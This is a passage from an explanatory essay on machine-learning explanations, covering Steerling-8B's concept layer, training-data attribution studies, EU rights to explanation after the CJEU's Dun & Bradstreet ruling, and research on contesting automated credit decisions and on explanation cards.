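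Although the division is exact, not every contribution is understandable. The known and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure does not show how much comes from named concepts. A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, so its label would be misleading even though its contribution was numerically correct. When they showed people the words most typical of a concept, 55% of the responses rated them as clearly forming a recognisable idea. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people gave the generated names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

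For input words, the model uses integrated gradients, with the marker that hid words during training as the baseline. Because the model was trained with this marker in place of missing text, there is much less doubt about the baseline. Some doubt remains because integrated gradients also evaluates points between the marker and the real word, and training never used such mixtures.

On benchmarks, Steerling-8B fell about 10% short of models that used more computing power, so the concept layer may not explain the whole gap. Comparing small models trained with and without the layer isolates its effect better. In those models, the layer caused a modest, fixed change in how performance improved with computing power, and the loss did not grow with model size. Removing the remainder would have made the concepts account for everything, but performance fell so much without it that Guide Labs kept it.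 Scores on a test of general knowledge also fell late in training, which the company traced to hiding too many words at once.

The concepts should also let a user steer the model by strengthening one of them. After the main phase of training, strengthening a concept put more of it into the text than asking for it in the prompt did. But the average quality rating was 0.97 out of 2, compared with 1.59 for prompting, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the model not having been trained with such changes, and added a steering phase to the next stage of training. Even an explanation built into a model therefore needs to be tested by intervening on the model.

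Steerling-8B also retrieves training text for each passage it writes. It averages its internal numbers over the passage, and a small network converts the average into the format used by an index of the 11 billion training passages. A search then returns the closest matches. Madsen and colleagues describe this as similarity and "do not claim training influence". The similarity is also indirect, because another model produced the numbers in the index.

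### Why post-hoc methods remain necessary

Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training makes a model organise its calculations in ways people understand, so the structure that post-hoc methods are meant to find may not exist. This is a good reason to design new models differently. If a bank replaced its lending model with an interpretable one, it could explain the new model's decisions, but it would still need a post-hoc method to explain why the old model refused someone last year.

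The person who needs the explanation may also be unable to build a new model. An outside auditor can run LIME on a lender's model but cannot choose its design. Madsen and colleagues expect their constraints to give weaker guarantees when developers add them only during fine-tuning, so converting an existing language model would not give the full benefit.

A fixed list of concepts also covers only what its makers found in their sample of documents. Nobody had listed the watermark on the horse pictures as a concept before a heat map revealed it. In a model like Steerling-8B, such a shortcut could end up among the unnamed concepts or in the remainder, and someone would have to investigate it with much the same tools as in any other model. The choice is easier for small tables of data. A lender that can get good predictions from a model with a handful of parameters can read the model directly,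 though it would still have to retrain the model to learn what each past customer's record contributed.

### What people want from training examples

Researchers designed most attribution methods before asking who would use them. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) found through interviews that people who build models and people who use them have different priorities, although both groups liked the idea of learning about a model through its data. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed six developers and four users of AI systems in fields such as health care and recruitment. None of the ten had heard of training data attribution. The users generally had little interest in the training data or no time to look at it, while for the developers,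 faulty data was the main cause of errors.

The researchers then surveyed 31 people with model-building experience. Each one investigated a mistake by a bird classifier and another by a credit-scoring model, using a mock-up that could show between one and ten training examples. They never chose one or two examples, and they chose ten 64% of the time. Ten was the maximum, so some might have wanted more. Participants said that several examples gave a better overview and helped them check their own theory of the error.

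They did not agree on what should make an example relevant:

| Change to the training data | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Give the example more weight | 39% |
| Remove it | 38% |
| Change its label | 23% |

The choice depended on what each person thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspected a wrong label wanted to see the effect of correcting it, while someone who thought the data lacked variety wanted to add more. Attribution methods don't suit the second case well because they can rank only existing examples. No participant chose the field's standard question, how removing one example changes the loss. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages are rough, but the preference for groups was strong for both tasks.

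Once the training examples are ranked, someone still has to decide which ones to show. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem. One method ranks the whole training set, and another selects between 1 and 25 examples for a person to read. The ten highest-ranked examples may be near copies of one another, but Nguyen and colleagues' participants wanted a varied list that was short enough to manage.

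Non-experts may need protection from explanations that are too convincing. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes studies in which explanations based on examples often made non-experts rely more on an AI system's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. Longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. In one of the studies, participants said they would rather ask questions in a conversation than receive a fixed explanation, and that they wanted to know whether the explanation itself was correct.

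## Using an explanation to challenge a decision

A person refused credit may care more about getting the decision reversed than about understanding the model. Researchers call seeking a reversal contesting the decision. In recourse, by contrast, the applicant accepts the decision and asks what to change before applying again. Being told "You would have got the loan with a year in your job" is useful to an applicant who can reapply in four months, but much less useful to one who thinks the lender was wrong to refuse her today.

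### What EU law gives a refused applicant

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes about people without human involvement. If a lender is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the applicant has consented, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. She is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

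A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under an earlier ruling, an agency's score can itself count as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

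| What the applicant may want | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Which of her own data the agency used, and how | She has a right to an explanation |
| Whether those data are correct | She has a right to see and check them |
| How far different data would have changed the result | A court may accept this as a sufficient explanation |
| The formula or algorithm | Not a sufficient explanation by itself |
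| Other people's data or trade secrets, if the explanation contains them | The agency must give them to a court or data protection authority, which decides what she may see |
| The records that trained a model | The ruling does not mention them |

An expert in the Austrian case wanted the agency to disclose a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that the woman could check her own. Those scores would show how the rule treated other people, but not whose records had influenced the rule.

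The small lender's applicant could therefore find out that her eight months in the job counted against her and that a year would have been enough, but not that her 25% risk came from the records of ten workers at a closed factory. She could argue that those records are part of the "logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted broadly. But the explanation the court described concerns how a company uses the applicant's own data, so her argument would go beyond the ruling.

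Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, adds another right to an explanation. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the organisation using the system what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, according to the summary in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the GDPR right, this does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help when a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and it does not mention training records either.

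The date from which applicants can rely on Article 86 is uncertain. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The postponement covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the amendment did not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). If Article 86 is one of these, it has applied since August 2026. A lender could still reply that the article depends on the high-risk category, whose rules do not apply until December 2027. Until this is settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

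### Why an error nearby is not enough

Even a good explanation may not give the applicant grounds for reversing the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would, judged by the lender's own principles. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with features x defaults, and p̂(x) the model's estimate. The small lender refuses anyone with an estimate above 20%. A refusal is wrong given the applicant's features if

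p̂(x) > 20% but p(x) ≤ 20%

A refusal can also be right given the applicant's features even though she would have repaid. A lender that works with probabilities expects some mistakes like this.

| Evidence | The most it can show | Does producing it involve training? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with a belief about the direction of a feature's effect | A risk estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | No |
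| A counterfactual, with a belief that similar people should get the same decision | A decision is wrong for her or someone similar | No |
| An anchor, with a reason that should justify the opposite decision | A decision is wrong for her or someone similar | No |
| Equally good models that disagree | There is at least a certain chance that the decision is wrong given her features | Yes |
| Wrong entries in her file | The decision is wrong given her true features | No |
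| Neglected evidence | The decision is wrong given further facts about her | No |

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with twelve months in her job instead of eight. If she is right to think that four months should make no difference, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But it could be the hypothetical acceptance, in which case the lender should refuse her either way.

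With LIME, the conflict may not involve a wrong decision at all. Imagine that its formula shows the predicted risk falling as the requested loan gets larger, although a larger loan should never lower the risk. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must then be inaccurate somewhere nearby, provided that LIME samples the features independently from a small neighbourhood and its formula fits well enough:

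average of (g − p̂)² < variance of wₖzₖ

Here g is LIME's formula, wₖ is the coefficient for the loan amount, and zₖ is the loan amount in the altered copies. Inaccuracy in the model's risk estimates can be harmless. Suppose the model estimates a 31% risk for a small loan and 29% for a larger one, when the true risk is 30% for both. Both refusals are still right, even though the estimates are wrong.

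An anchor might be the rule that the model refuses people with less than a year in their job. A person might believe that large savings are a sufficient reason to accept someone. If that belief is correct, and enough of the cases near the applicant's combine large savings with less than a year in a job, the model must decide at least one of them wrongly, though not necessarily hers. But if the belief is correct and she has large savings, she could win without the anchor.

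All these results assume that the person's belief is correct, but often it isn't. For example, a lender can properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult. Very high incomes may also go with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default. In such cases, a conflict between the belief and the explanation does not show whether the model is wrong.

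### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. One comes from training several models by the same procedure on the same data, changing only choices such as the random seed or the learning rate. If the resulting models are equally good overall but disagree about an applicant, the lender has no good reason to trust the one it happened to choose. Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse her and 30 accept her. If she should have been accepted, the 70 are wrong, and if not, the 30 are. Either way,

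chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that refuse, share that accept)

which is about 30% here. The models may disagree because her risk is close to the limit, with estimates such as 19% and 21%, or because the data say little about people like her and the estimates are far apart.

This is stronger evidence that the decision was arbitrary than that it was wrong. The chance of a mistake that the theorem guarantees can never exceed 50%, and the theorem gives no level at which the lender should reverse its decision. Agreement among the models also does little to show that the decision was right, because they all learned from the same records. The small lender's training involves no randomness, so repeating it would always give the applicant 25%, even though that figure reflects one factory's closure. The method retrains the model with every record still in the data,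 so it does not show which records mattered.

An applicant has a much clearer case when her own file contains wrong entries. If the lender recorded eight months in her job but she can prove she has been there for three years, running the same model on the corrected form gives 8% and she should get the loan. The lender could object only by doubting its own model. Other errors might include a duplicate entry in her credit history or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Finding such errors requires access to her file and ideally a way to try other values in the model, but no retraining.

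An explanation is an inefficient way to find such errors. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio. Showing her the whole file is simpler and would reveal any incorrect entry. But it would not reveal errors in other people's files, and correcting those would require retraining.

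She could also present evidence that wasn't in the model's input. Freiesleben and colleagues compare her to a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They prove that, for ideal models, using additional features can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the lender has no ideal model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters.

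The relevant fact about the small lender's applicant is that she works in a hospital. Suppose none of the other 30 newcomers in the records worked at the closed factory. Then every newcomer from another employer repaid. If their true default rate were 20%, the chance of 30 repayments in a row would be about 0.1%. This is a strong argument for giving her the loan, and it doesn't require retraining the model. But the evidence is in the training records, which she has no clear right to see.

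Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express one's point of view could include submitting new facts, and the right to an explanation could include trying other inputs or learning how often equally good models disagree. The CJEU's remark about explaining the effect of different data fits part of this reading, but it does not require companies to train extra models or let applicants query one. Companies could also object to the cost and the risk to trade secrets. The researchers reply that a lender that cannot support a real challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

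### Evidence for a review

An applicant may not need to prove the whole case at the start. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence that justifies a review, and a counterfactual can be enough for a review. If a hiring model would have offered a rejected candidate an interview had he been white, a person has good reason to look at the case again. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

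Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of changes to n features, each with one alternative value, takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries, or 1,023 for ten features. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose a limited number of queries themselves, with help from case workers who know the law and the model. The limit is necessary because enough queries can let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information.

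### When the two sides want different things

Letting the applicant choose the queries also reduces the lender's control over what she learns. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centres on the problem that a lender has little reason to give the most revealing explanation to a customer who may challenge it. The lender can avoid giving that explanation without lying, because it can choose among methods that disagree, as well as their settings, the model and the reference data.

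These choices allow many different explanations of the same decision. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person with a common type of model. When they switched to another type, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a typical person still worked. The small lender could hide the role of job length by choosing other newcomers as the baseline for SHAP, which would then correctly give job length a score of zero.

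The CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" rules out an invented justification, but it leaves open which of several correct explanations a lender should give. An examiner acting for the applicant could check whether an explanation matches the model by running the model on other inputs. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner might as well ignore the explanation and test the model directly for discrimination or other problems. This argument is convincing for an examiner with access to the model, but applicants usually lack that access, and a correct explanation can still be better for them than nothing.

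### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state what the recipient may conclude from it. They call the result an explanation card. Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it, then adds conditions:

- The advice still holds if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account.
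- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- A change in her job or in the number of people who depend on her could lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings get the same decision and the same advice.

An ordinary counterfactual would contain only the advice about savings, and few people would guess that opening a checking account could make that advice useless. To write the card, the lender has to find the range of inputs for which the advice remains valid. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a range is informative, as defined in their earlier work. A very small range may still not help an applicant whose circumstances change while she is saving.

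They also designed a SHAP card for doctors. A doctor might notice that age has higher SHAP scores in older patients and conclude that a 43-year-old's predicted risk would rise if she were older. But in one of the researchers' examples, the predicted risk fell when they increased only the patient's age, because the scores of other features can change too. The card therefore shows how much the prediction changes with age for the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to use the SHAP scores to infer how age would change the predicted risk.

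The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. A lender would still choose which explanation to put on the card, so the conflict of interest remains. But the card commits the lender to specific statements. If an applicant meets all the conditions and the lender refuses her again, she can show that one of those statements was false. This helps her hold the lender to its advice, but not show that the original refusal was a mistake. For example, the small lender could truthfully promise to accept her after a year in the job, whatever her income, without mentioning that its rule came from the closure of a factory where she never worked.
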